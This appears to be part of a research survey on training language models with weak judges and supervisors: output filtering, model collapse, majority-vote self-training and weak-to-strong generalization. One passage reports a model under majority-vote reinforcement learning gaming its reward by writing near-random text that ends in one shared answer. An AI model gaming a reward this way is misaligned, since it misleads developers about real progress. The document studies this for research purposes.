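Lee and Liang varied both settings. This table shows the average gain on the two final maths tests.

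| Solutions per question | 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.2 | +3.6 | +1.5 |
| 4 | +3.2 | +4.4 | +3.7 |
| 8 | +3.6 | +4.1 | +8.4 |

The strictest filter did best with eight solutions per question but worst with one, as we would expect if it left too little to train on. But the pattern is not very regular. Eight of the nine results lie between 1.5 and 4.4 points, and the advice to combine many samples with a strict filter depends heavily on the ninth. In coding, one solution and three rounds gained 4.1 points, almost the same as eight solutions and five rounds. In science, the setting that did best on the tests used to choose checkpoints gained only 2.3 points on the final tests, less than unfiltered training.

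### What a filter loses

Even a perfect judge shifts the training set towards easy problems, because the generator answers those correctly more often. With 192 samples per problem, a problem the generator gets right 90% of the time yields about 173 correct answers, while one it gets right 5% of the time yields about 10. In *Is it RL or Data?*, a third of the mixed problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers that passed the filter. Five of the 100 problems had no correct answers among their samples.

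As this imbalance would suggest, fine-tuning did little to help the generator on hard test problems, where it scored 29% before and between 23% and 30% afterwards. GRPO, with the same judge and problems, reached between 41% and 58%. GRPO compares answers to the same problem, so an easy problem can't dominate training just by supplying more correct answers.

Developers can reduce the imbalance by limiting how many answers they keep per problem. When Lee and Liang trained on every accepted solution instead of one per question, the gain in maths fell from 8.4 points to 4.9, even though the training set was larger. Removing the easiest and hardest problems worked less well. In *Is it RL or Data?*, fine-tuning on problems the generator solved only some of the time was no better than fine-tuning on the full mixture.

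A weak judge makes the loss worse. Zhou and colleagues found that judges reject more correct answers on hard problems. The rare correct answers are therefore the most likely to be discarded.

### When a smaller set is better

If hard problems are so valuable, developers might do better to keep only those. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) work out when this is true for a linear classifier. A generator labels the examples, and a judge keeps either the hard ones or the easy ones. An example is hard if it lies close to the judge's boundary between the two classes. In one version of the theory, the judge selects by difficulty alone, and in another it also drops examples whose labels it disagrees with.

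The theory measures the generator by ρ, the cosine of the angle between its rule and the true one. Its error rate is

arccos(ρ) / π,

so a generator with ρ = 0.95 mislabels about 10% of examples. The same formula gives the judge's error rate from the angle between the judge's rule and the truth.

Dohmatob and colleagues study selection by difficulty alone, when a fixed share of the data is kept. They prove that if data is plentiful and the judge is nearly perfect, it is best to keep the hardest examples when the generator is also nearly perfect and the easiest when it is poor. In their simulations, a small set of hard examples beat the full set only when data was plentiful and the generator was strong. Otherwise, the full set was better.

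An experiment on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, fits the theory. A model labelled the images and then selected from its own labels, so the judge was as strong as the generator. Keeping easy examples worked better when the model had learned from 160,000 images, while keeping hard examples worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million.

Dohmatob and colleagues use the same idea to explain conflicting results from language models. Qwen2.5-32B scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully chosen maths solutions, compared with 53.3% after fine-tuning on the pool of 59,000 they came from. But on the hardest AIME questions, a different study reported 28.4% after training on 1,000 examples and 64.9% after a million. In their view, the model was already strong on typical questions and only needed refining, but was weak on the hardest ones and needed more data.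 This is plausible, but the datasets differed in more than size, and 10,000 examples did better on the hard questions than one set of 114,000. A stronger model also wrote many of the solutions, so the models in these studies were not learning from their own outputs.

The main limitation for weak judges is the assumption that the judge is nearly perfect. In this model, a judge makes most of its mistakes near its own boundary, where the "hard" examples are. A developer who asks a weak judge to check labels and keep only hard examples would therefore select the cases where the judge's verdicts are least reliable.

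### Filters in released models

Developers already train models on selected outputs at large scale, usually selecting them with an answer key or another check on correctness. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training specialist models and then using rejection sampling on their outputs to build data for the final model. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's developers sampled from a partly trained version of the model and kept 600,000 reasoning examples, all with correct answers. They added about 200,000 non-reasoning examples.

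*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for robots and other physical systems, adds a language model to the answer check. A solution passes only if its answer is right and the language model finds its reasoning coherent and grounded in the image. About a million examples passed. The developers used them to train an earlier checkpoint instead of continuing to train the generator.

*OneSearch-VL* (2026) used a weaker judge in training a model to research questions about images and videos. Seed 2.0 Pro, a 2026 model from ByteDance, wrote the solutions, and GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, checked the final answers. GPT-4o would almost certainly do worse than Seed 2.0 Pro on the tasks, but it had the reference answers, so it only had to decide whether each final answer meant the same thing as the reference.

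*FineInstructions* (2026) used a small judge without an answer key. Flow Judge, a 3.8-billion-parameter model built for grading, scored synthetic question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 4. The judge could compare each answer with the document it came from, which is easier than knowing the answer.

Developers sometimes check a cheap judge against a more capable one. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), a paper on training models to decide what permissions an AI agent should give its helpers, GLM-5.2 accepted 2,871 examples and rejected 1,542. It agreed with GPT-6 Sol on 91% of a sample of 100. If both models accept about 65% of examples, they would agree about 54% of the time by chance. The agreement is substantial, but it doesn't establish accuracy, because both models may accept the same bad examples.

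*daVinci-Agency* (2026) trained GLM-4.6 on its own attempts at long software tasks, with and without filtering them first. The model's average score across five benchmarks was 0.405 before training, 0.205 after training on unfiltered attempts and 0.421 after training on filtered ones. Training on filtered attempts gave a score 0.216 higher than training on unfiltered ones, but only 0.016 higher than the original model's, so nearly all of the filter's benefit came from preventing damage.

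## What happens when selection and training are repeated?

After one round of training, developers can sample from the improved generator, filter its new outputs and train again. In most experiments the gains shrink after a few rounds, and in some the generator ends up worse than it was at its peak, so repeating the process may not be enough for a modest judge to produce a very good generator.

Repeatedly training models on generated outputs without a filter usually makes them worse. Suppose a generator gives a certain correct answer 1% of the time and developers collect 100 of its outputs. There is a 37% chance that the answer is missing from the collection. If it is, a model that imitates the collection exactly will never give that answer, and neither will any model trained on its outputs. Model collapse happens as each round loses more of the rare outputs and each model inherits the previous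 one's mistakes. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) likens this process to a language passing through a chain of learners, which amplifies each learner's bias towards frequent or simple forms.

Amin and colleagues saw this when they trained Gemma 2 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on its own unfiltered GSM8K solutions for five rounds. The share of training problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 63% to 39%. But collapse is not inevitable. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) points out that repeated self-training has long succeeded in older areas of machine learning, and that mixing in real data at each round can reduce the damage.

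A judge can prevent collapse by adding information from outside the generator, but how much it can add over many rounds depends on whether it keeps making the same mistakes. For example, the earlier judge, with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.30, might filter a generator that is right 60% of the time and learns to imitate the accepted outputs exactly. If every wrong output has a fresh 30% chance of acceptance in each round, accuracy rises to 80%, then 91%, then 97%. But if the judge always accepts the same outputs, the first round removes everything it would ever reject, so accuracy stays at 80%.

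### When a model judges itself

Song and colleagues repeated selection and training with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K. Each model judged its own solutions, so the judge was as strong as the generator. The researchers then trained each model on the solutions it had accepted. The generation–verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size.

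The gap disappeared after one round when the 7-billion-parameter model judged solutions by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", without reasoning first. This method tended to push accuracy on each question close to 0% or 100% immediately, which left little to select from. In the first round of the main experiment, the two smallest models improved by more than the gap could explain because they had also learned to put their answers in the required format.

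Training made the models' answers more accurate but less varied. With more rounds, pass@k rose when k was small and fell when k was large. Song and colleagues suggest that the models could not recognize rare correct answers, so training removed those answers.

An example with two questions shows how this would produce both changes. Suppose a generator gets the first question right 60% of the time and the second 5% of the time. The judge recognizes the correct answer to the first but rejects the correct answer to the second. After a few rounds, the generator gets the first question right 95% of the time and never gets the second one right.

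| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one attempt | 32.5% | 47.5% |
| Questions solved at least once in 64 attempts | 98% | 50% |

A developer who measured only the first row would see steady progress. But the generator can no longer answer the second question correctly, so even a perfect judge brought in later would have no correct answer to select.

When a model judges itself, training can also change the judge. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model judged each of its answers to logic puzzles several times, and the researchers trained it on the clearest verdicts. After one round, it was better at solving and judging. But *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes how a model trained by reinforcement learning on its own verdicts can drift towards accepting everything.

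### Adding new answers

Since a filter can't supply answers that the generator never samples, Amin and colleagues combine it with their weak labeler. Each round of their procedure has four steps:

1. The current model writes k answers to every training prompt.
2. An exact quality check keeps a correct answer for each prompt that has one.
3. The weak labeler writes one new answer to each of the remaining prompts. At least a fraction β of these answers must be correct, but nobody has to know which ones.
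4. The developers add the answers from steps 2 and 3 to all the earlier training data and train the next model on the total.

The labeler's answers have a fixed total weight, α, in each round's data. Amin and colleagues prove that the final model will answer a random training prompt correctly with probability at least 1 − ε if the number of rounds, T, is at least

log(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1,

and k is at least (2 log T + log |P|)/β, where |P| is the number of prompts. The guarantee itself holds with probability at least 1 − 1/T. Setting α equal to ε makes the number of rounds grow roughly as log(1/ε)/β. For example, if only 10% of the labeler's answers are correct and the goal is 99% accuracy, 74 rounds are enough. With 7,000 prompts, the model would have to write about 175 answers to each prompt in every round.

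The proof works because the labeler solves at least a fraction β of the remaining prompts in each round. After t rounds, the model still can't solve at most (1 − β)^t of the prompts. As fewer prompts remain, each of the labeler's answers gets a larger share of the fixed weight, so a new correct answer outweighs the wrong ones from earlier rounds. The next model gives that correct answer with probability at least β, which is often enough for it to appear among k samples, and the quality check adds it to the training data again in later rounds.

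The judge in this theorem is never wrong. The weak part is the labeler, which supplies answers the generator could not find. So the theorem doesn't show that a weak judge is enough.

The condition on β is also more demanding than it looks, because it applies to the hardest prompts left over from every earlier round. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people who can solve only the easiest coding problems would get far fewer of the remaining ones right. They hope the improving model will help by writing almost correct solutions that people can fix.

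Amin and colleagues tested the procedure on Gemma 2 2B, using an answer key as the judge. The labeler was the original version of the model, and in each round it made 56,000 attempts, divided among the problems the current model had failed. The table gives results on GSM8K.

| Training | Training problems, one attempt | Training problems, eight attempts | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 62.6% | 21.9% |
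| One round on human-written solutions | 37.0% | 74.4% | 36.9% |
| Five rounds, unfiltered | 13.9% | 39.3% | 15.3% |
| Five rounds, filtered | 49.7% | 72.8% | 37.1% |
| Five rounds, filtered, with labeler | 57.4% | 84.3% | 44.6% |

On new problems, five rounds of filtering did as well as training on human-written solutions, and the labeler added another 7.5 points. When the labeler worked on randomly chosen problems instead of the failed ones, the model reached 42.0%, so about two-thirds of that gain didn't depend on targeting the failed problems.

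The labeler in this version had more help than the theorem requires, because the researchers used the answer key to pick out its correct answers to each problem, if there were any. This made the labeler closer to a second round of sampling and exact checking than to an outside expert who is often wrong. In another version, the researchers mixed the labeler's correct answers with an equal number of wrong ones, and the model still reached 43.8%.

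Results on 374 Python problems show the limits of filtering more clearly. Filtering raised the accuracy of a single attempt from 22.7% to 62.6%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts stayed at about 70%. With the labeler, that share rose to 84%. These were training problems, however. On new Python problems, the model scored between 31% and 34% after filtering, with or without the labeler.

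### The long-run effect of a biased judge

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study what happens when the judge is wrong in a consistent direction. They use linear regression, which estimates the coefficients θ\* that relate inputs x to outputs y. The generator first estimates θ\* from a limited amount of real data and uses that estimate to produce new outputs. The judge accepts or rejects each output, and the generator computes its next estimate from the accepted ones.

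The judge has its own idea of the coefficients, θ_c, which Yi and colleagues call its knowledge center. It accepts an output if

|y − x·θ_c| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ_c,

where r sets how lenient it is and σ_c allows for noise. The distance between θ_c and θ\* is the judge's bias.

The first estimate contains random error because it comes from limited data. In a single round, filtering reduces this error by removing outputs far from the judge's predictions, but it also pulls the estimate towards the judge's own mistakes. Yi and colleagues prove that the reduction in random error outweighs this pull if the judge is accurate enough and accepts enough outputs.

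Over many rounds, the pull towards the judge wins. After k rounds, the expected squared distance between the estimate and θ_c is at most

ρ^(2k) · (the initial expected squared distance) + sampling noise,

where ρ is less than 1. If the number of accepted outputs keeps growing from round to round, the noise disappears and the estimate converges to θ_c, whether or not θ_c is correct. A stricter judge makes it converge faster, but to the same place.

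Suppose the true value is 10, the generator's estimate is 12 and the judge's center is 7. The judge is weaker than the generator because its answer is off by 3 and the generator's by 2. If each round moves the estimate a fifth of the way to the judge's center, and we ignore noise, the estimate changes as follows.

| Round | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 0.2 |
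| 3 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Limit | 7.0 | 3.0 |

The weaker judge helps the generator a lot for two rounds because their errors are in opposite directions. By round 8, the judge has made the generator worse than it was at the start. A developer with a few gold labels could stop after round 2, but one who looked only at the judge's acceptance rate would have no reason to stop.

Without a judge, the estimate drifts randomly as each round adds more sampling noise, which is the simplest form of model collapse. With an unbiased judge, the estimate converges to the truth over repeated rounds, but a single round would not be enough even with unlimited data.

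In this model, the judge compares each output with its own prediction, so a judge that is bad at producing answers is also biased. An exact checker, such as a program that applies the rules of Sudoku, can be bad at producing answers without being biased. The long-run limit depends on which outputs the judge favors, and it equals the judge's own ability only when judging and producing are the same task.

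Yi and colleagues also tested a small image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits. The judge was a network trained on up to 60,000 real images to tell real images from generated ones. In each of 40 rounds, the researchers kept the 10% of images that the judge rated most realistic for each digit and retrained the generator on them. With the best judge, the generator scored 21.2 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Judges trained on fewer real images stopped helping sooner, and some made the generator worse. Retraining on unfiltered images made it much worse.

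The judge couldn't draw digits, but it had been trained on up to 120 times as many real examples as the generator, so its selections gave the generator information from that larger dataset. Yi and colleagues think the improvement stopped partly because the judge rejected too many of the digit styles that the generator drew poorly.

They also repeated Feng and colleagues' news-summary experiment for 15 rounds with a 135-million-parameter model. The judge was again an oracle that compared the model's summaries with human-written ones. The model improved over the early rounds and then leveled off. Without filtering, its score fluctuated around the starting level and didn't collapse. Because the judge had the human-written summaries, this experiment doesn't test whether a biased judge would eventually make a language model worse.

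### Why an exact judge needs varied outputs

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) also studies linear regression, but its judge knows the truth and accepts any output within a tolerance δ of it. The generator adds random noise of size σ to its predictions, much as a higher sampling temperature makes a language model's answers more varied.

They find that too little noise prevents the generator from improving. Suppose it predicts 12 for a question whose answer is 10, and the judge accepts anything from 9.5 to 10.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the judge will essentially never accept an output for this question. It will accept outputs only where the generator was already nearly right, so training mostly repeats what the generator knows. With a standard deviation of 2, about 12% of the outputs are accepted by chance, and these teach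 the generator something new. With a standard deviation of 20, only about 2% are accepted, so most of the computation is wasted.

When the tolerance is small enough relative to the noise, and the initial error is no larger than the noise, each round multiplies what is left of the initial squared error by at most

2(δ/σ)⁴ / 9.

If a tolerance of half the noise is small enough, less than 1.5% of that error remains after one round. After many rounds, the remaining error is mostly sampling error, which falls as the generator produces more outputs per round. If the tolerance is large relative to the noise, the number of rounds needed to remove a given share of the error grows at least in proportion to (δ/σ)², so a tolerance ten times the noise could require on the order of 100 rounds.

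This is a second way repeated training can stall. In Yi and colleagues' analysis, the generator stops improving because it has absorbed the judge's bias. Here the judge is unbiased, but the generator's outputs may be too similar for the judge's verdicts to be useful. Song and colleagues' models lost variety with each round, so they may have been heading for both problems.

A stricter judge can also increase a model's error when developers update only some of its parameters, a common way to save memory. The frozen parameters keep their errors, and a strict judge leaves fewer examples for correcting the rest. Sheen and Zhou tested this on real data by training a small model to predict how similar people would rate two sentences. Intermediate levels of both noise and strictness gave the lowest error, even when they updated all the parameters. They trained for only one round, and the human ratings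 used for judging were themselves noisy.

### Training on majority votes

If no outside judge is available, developers can treat the generator's most common answer as correct. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. The model wrote 32 solutions to each maths problem, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that reached the majority answer. The generator's vote served as the judge, which changed during training.

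At first this worked about as well as training with gold labels (the answer key). Accuracy on three separate competition tests roughly doubled at its peak. With two of the training sets, the best scores essentially matched those from gold labels. With the third, DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, the model improved for about 400 to 600 steps and reached 75% of the gold-label model's final performance. Then its accuracy collapsed, while the gold-label model kept improving.

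At the same time, the reward rose sharply. The model had started writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Since the reward measured only agreement, giving one answer to everything earned a perfect score. The model also collapsed when the researchers trained it for more than two passes on one of the easier training sets.

Three changes prevented or delayed the collapse:

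- The researchers could stop training at the right time by checking accuracy on a small labelled set, equal to 1% of DAPO.
- They could take the majority votes from the original model and keep them fixed. Training was then much more stable and worked about as well.
- They could train on only the easiest third of the problems. The model kept improving through three passes over the data, and its performance was comparable to training with gold labels on the full set.

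The second result suggests that updating the votes added little information. Most of the benefit came from the original model's votes, as the sharpening account predicts. The third result doesn't depend on an answer key, because the researchers could also identify easy problems by how often the original model's answers agreed.

### Why voting worked on mazes and arithmetic

Voting kept working for much longer in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 14-million-parameter models on easy problems with correct answers, then had them answer slightly harder problems and trained them on the results. The models' accuracy on those harder problems determined whether the next round would work.

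In one task, the models had to find the path between two points in a maze. They first learned from 5 million solved examples with paths of up to 9 steps, and each round added one step. Without filtering, the models got worse and the process broke down. When the researchers kept only answers that three separately trained models agreed on, the models eventually solved mazes with paths of 30 steps. This worked about as well as filtering with a program that checked whether each move was legal and whether the path ended in the right place. The models that voted were as strong as the generator, but the program could check paths but not find them.

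Voting also improved the data for multiplication. When multiplying five-digit by six-digit numbers, five models were right 31% of the time on average, but answers that at least four of them agreed on were right 93.3% of the time. After 31 rounds of voting and filtering out suspiciously short answers, models that had started with five-digit numbers could multiply nine-digit numbers almost perfectly.

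Several differences could explain why voting worked here but failed in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment. Lee and colleagues' voters were separately trained models, so they were less likely to make the same mistakes than 32 samples from one model. Lee and colleagues also discarded problems without strong agreement, whereas Shafayat and colleagues always used the most common answer. Finally, Lee and colleagues kept the original correct examples in the training data and used supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't directly reward agreement. No experiment separates these explanations, but fixed votes and easier problems both helped in Shafayat and colleagues' work, which suggests that the changing judge and the difficulty of the problems both contributed to the collapse.

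The gradual increase in difficulty also explains how the models got so far beyond their starting ability. On an easier task, adding numbers written with their digits reversed, they went from 16 digits to 100 without any filter. A model that has learned to add 16-digit numbers can usually add 17-digit ones, so training on its own answers makes the next length reachable. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the models worked on the same kind of problem in every round and had no similar way to reach new answers.

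Repeating the process works only while nearly all of the answers are correct. Lee and colleagues describe an "error avalanche", in which mistakes at one length cause more mistakes at the next until accuracy crashes. When they deliberately added errors to the reversed-addition data, the models tolerated them up to a point, and that point was higher after 20 rounds than after 5. Realistic errors, such as a missing digit or a digit off by one, did more damage than random numbers. As training continued, the models also memorized their old mistakes, which made them less likely to correct them.

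## Can a model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels surpass the supervisor?

In most of the experiments so far, the generator wrote the answers it trained on. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model called the supervisor writes the answers, and a stronger model called the student trains on them. The student usually ends up better than the supervisor, even though it has only the supervisor's answers to imitate. How much better depends heavily on the task.

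The founding experiment came from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They used small models as stand-ins for people and larger ones as stand-ins for those future systems. Each test had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on gold labels for part of a dataset, then have it label the rest. This model is the supervisor.
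2. Fine-tune a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on gold labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the student could do.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 12/20, or 60%. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

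All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. The table shows the results of plain fine-tuning on the supervisor's labels.

| Task | What the model predicts | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | One of two labels, such as whether an answer is correct | Over 20% even across very wide gaps, and often over 50% for the largest students |
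| Chess puzzles | The best move | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, and over 40% for some narrow gaps |
| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot replies a person preferred | About 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but the gains were smallest on reward modelling, the task of training a judge. This was also the most realistic of the three tasks, because its data came from the reward models for ChatGPT.

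### Helping the student to disagree

Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language datasets by rewarding the student for trusting its own predictions. They call this an auxiliary confidence loss. Let w be the probability that the supervisor gives to "correct", and let s be the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The student trains towards the target

(1 − α)·w + α·s,

where α rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students during the first fifth of training. Suppose the supervisor thinks an answer is probably wrong and gives w = 0.3, but the student leans towards "correct". With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so training favors the student's view.

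With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made results slightly worse when the student was small, because such a student's predictions are little more reliable than its supervisor's labels. The rounding also required knowing roughly what share of the labels should be "correct", which is practical only when there are few possible labels.

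Other methods worked on other tasks, but no method worked well on all three. On chess, the researchers did better by using a chain of models, each supervising one slightly larger than itself. This helped only a little on the language datasets and not at all on reward modelling. For reward modelling, first fine-tuning the student on the text of the chatbot replies, without the human preferences, raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points.

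### Why students surpass their supervisors

One reason a student can surpass its supervisor is that the supervisor's mistakes may be hard to reproduce. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students copied fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones, although all were trained to imitate the supervisor. A small model's mistakes may amount to noise for a larger model that understands the question better.

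The student may also have learned the relevant concept in pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which concept to use. Yao, Wang and colleagues tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), using hundreds of checkpoints from the pretraining of two model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students from early checkpoints failed to surpass their supervisors. The ability to do so appeared fairly abruptly later in pretraining and was greater in models whose internal activations represented high-level concepts more clearly.

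The student's PGR also depends on when training stops. A student that had unlimited data and fitted the labels perfectly would copy every mistake, and its PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues found that when the gap between the models was large, students often improved at first and then got worse before they had seen all the data once. On the language datasets, stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Finding that point required gold labels, so this isn't a usable method, but it shows how much students lose by learning the supervisor's mistakes.

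### The misfit theorem

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a formula for how much a student improves. They study tasks where the answer is a number, and they measure error as the average squared difference from the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's. Under their assumptions,

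student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

The student improves on the supervisor by at least as much as it fails to fit the supervisor's labels. For example, suppose the true answers for inputs 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2 and 3, and the student can only learn straight lines.

| Input | Truth | Supervisor | Student's best-fitting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

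The supervisor is off by 2, 1 and 2, for an average squared error of 3. The student is off by 1 each time, for an average squared error of 1. The student differs from the supervisor by 1, 2 and 1, so the misfit is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2, which equals the drop in error from 3 to 1.

The supervisor's answers are too high by 1 on average, and they also zigzag around the true line. The student can only fit a straight line, so it learned the average error of 1 but not the zigzag.

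The proof uses the same geometry. Among all the predictions the student could learn to make, the ones it makes are the closest point to the supervisor's. If the truth is also among those it could learn, the lines from the student's point to the supervisor's and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. A version of Pythagoras' theorem then gives the inequality.

The theorem assumes that:

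- the student can represent the truth exactly;
- the functions it can learn form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two is also in the set;
- training finds the best possible fit to the supervisor's labels.

The second assumption holds if developers train only the last linear layer of a network, but generally not if they fine-tune all of it. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the bound, with added error terms, for students that can only approximate the truth and that see limited data. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, using a different measure of misfit.

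Charikar and colleagues tested the theory by predicting properties of molecules, using eight small transformers to supervise a much larger one. The improvement closely tracked the misfit. On one dataset, subtracting the misfit from each supervisor's error correctly identified the best of the eight students. But that student's actual error was 1.07, above the simple formula's upper bound of 0.90, so the extra error terms were not negligible.

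A large misfit can also mean that the student is less accurate than its supervisor. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, making the model with the better representation the supervisor, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. A developer therefore has to know which model represents the task better before treating misfit as a sign of progress.

### Which mistakes students copy

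In the straight-line example, the student copied the mistake that it could represent. Burns and colleagues found the same pattern with simple classifiers that judged answers to science questions. In one version, the supervisor used only some of the features available to the student, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, and it barely improved on the supervisor. In another version, the researchers flipped gold labels at random until they were as accurate as that supervisor's labels. Students trained on these labels were much more accurate than the labels, because random mistakes have no pattern to learn.

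In another experiment, language models were trained on labels that were wrong on the longest questions. Length is easy to detect, and the students learned these mistakes much faster than those of a real supervisor.

In the most extreme test, every prompt included a sentence stating the supervisor's verdict, so the student could match the supervisor's labels perfectly by repeating it. The average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2%, and even with the confidence loss it fell from around 80% to 5%.

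Supervisors that always make the same kind of mistake are worse sources of labels than their accuracy suggests. In Yao and colleagues' theory, the student improves quickly at first, then reaches a limit set by the supervisor's bias, and more labels from the same supervisor don't raise that limit.

### The most accurate supervisor may not be the best

Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a supervisor's value depends on the part of its error that the student inherits. The most accurate of several supervisors can therefore be the wrong choice.

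In the straight-line example, the correct answers are 1, 2 and 3. Suppose supervisor A answers 2, 0 and 4, for an average squared error of 2, and supervisor B answers 2, 3 and 4, for an average squared error of 1. The best line through A's answers gives 1, 2 and 3, which is exactly right. The best line through B's answers gives 2, 3 and 4, so the student copies B's mistake in full. A is therefore the better supervisor here, even though its answers are less accurate.

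A developer who saw only the two supervisors' answers couldn't tell which supervisor to use. If the true answers were 2, 3 and 4, B would be perfect and A would produce the worse student. Li and Cai prove that in some cases even unlimited unlabelled data can't settle the choice. A few gold labels can settle it. In this example, one gold label for input 2 would be enough, since the answer is 2 in one case and 3 in the other. In general, the number of gold labels needed depends on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation.

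These results cover squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on their labels, such as a linear layer on top of a fixed network. Fine-tuning a whole language model breaks the linearity assumption. The general point still fits the experimental evidence, including Goel and colleagues' finding that students gain more from supervisors that are less similar to them.

### Choosing which labels to trust

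A developer can also filter the labels from a single supervisor. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels with the highest supervisor confidence. This helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%.

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) got better results with a separate judge. After the supervisor answers a question, the judge, a small neural network, uses the supervisor's internal activations at the last token to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The researchers trained the judge on questions with gold labels, used it to score answers to different questions of the same type, and trained the student on the highest-scoring answers. They compared this student with one trained on the same number of gold-labeled examples.

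| Task | Supervisor | Student | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2 1B, 43.1% | OLMo2 13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B, 52.6% | Qwen3 14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition maths | Qwen3 1.7B, 4.3% | Qwen3 4B | 10.9% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2 1B, 28.5% | OLMo2 13B | 0.0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
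| Chess puzzles | Qwen3 0.6B, 6.9% | Qwen3 14B | 0.0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report recovery, which is the student's improvement from training on weak labels as a share of its improvement from training on gold labels. Unlike PGR, recovery measures improvement from the student's accuracy before training. From top to bottom, recovery with trusted labels was 96%, 101%, 92%, 76% and 110%.

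The two measures can differ widely. In the first row, the student trained on random weak labels had a PGR of 83%, because it was already far better than its supervisor before training. Its recovery was only 12%, which better describes what it gained from the labels.

In the last row, the student did better with trusted weak labels than with gold labels. When the researchers replaced those weak labels with gold labels on the same puzzles, the student scored 43.6%, so most of the advantage came from the choice of puzzles, which tended to be easier, and not from the weak labels. Easiness doesn't fully explain the advantage, because the student scored only 35.9% when the researchers chose random puzzles with the same mix of difficulty.

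The gains also built up over several students. In a chain of models trained on chess, starting with Qwen3 0.6B, each student supervised a larger one. The 14-billion-parameter model at the end scored 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest model.

The main drawback is that training the trust function requires gold labels. The function worked on new questions in a familiar format but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. In maths, random weak labels already produced most of the gain, which left less room for the filter to improve results.

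If no gold labels are available for individual answers, developers can look for agreement among weak supervisors. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement to select data for training process reward models on step-by-step reasoning about whether switching off one gene affects another. Several weak supervisors label each step, and the researchers check whether the supervisors agree on that step and on the 20 most similar steps. They then balance the training set between steps with both kinds of agreement, one kind or neither, because keeping only the unanimous steps would leave too many trivial ones. The method reached competitive results with fewer labelled steps. However, the weak supervisors had access to the gold final answer, and supervisors that agree may still share a mistake.

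### Methods found by AI agents

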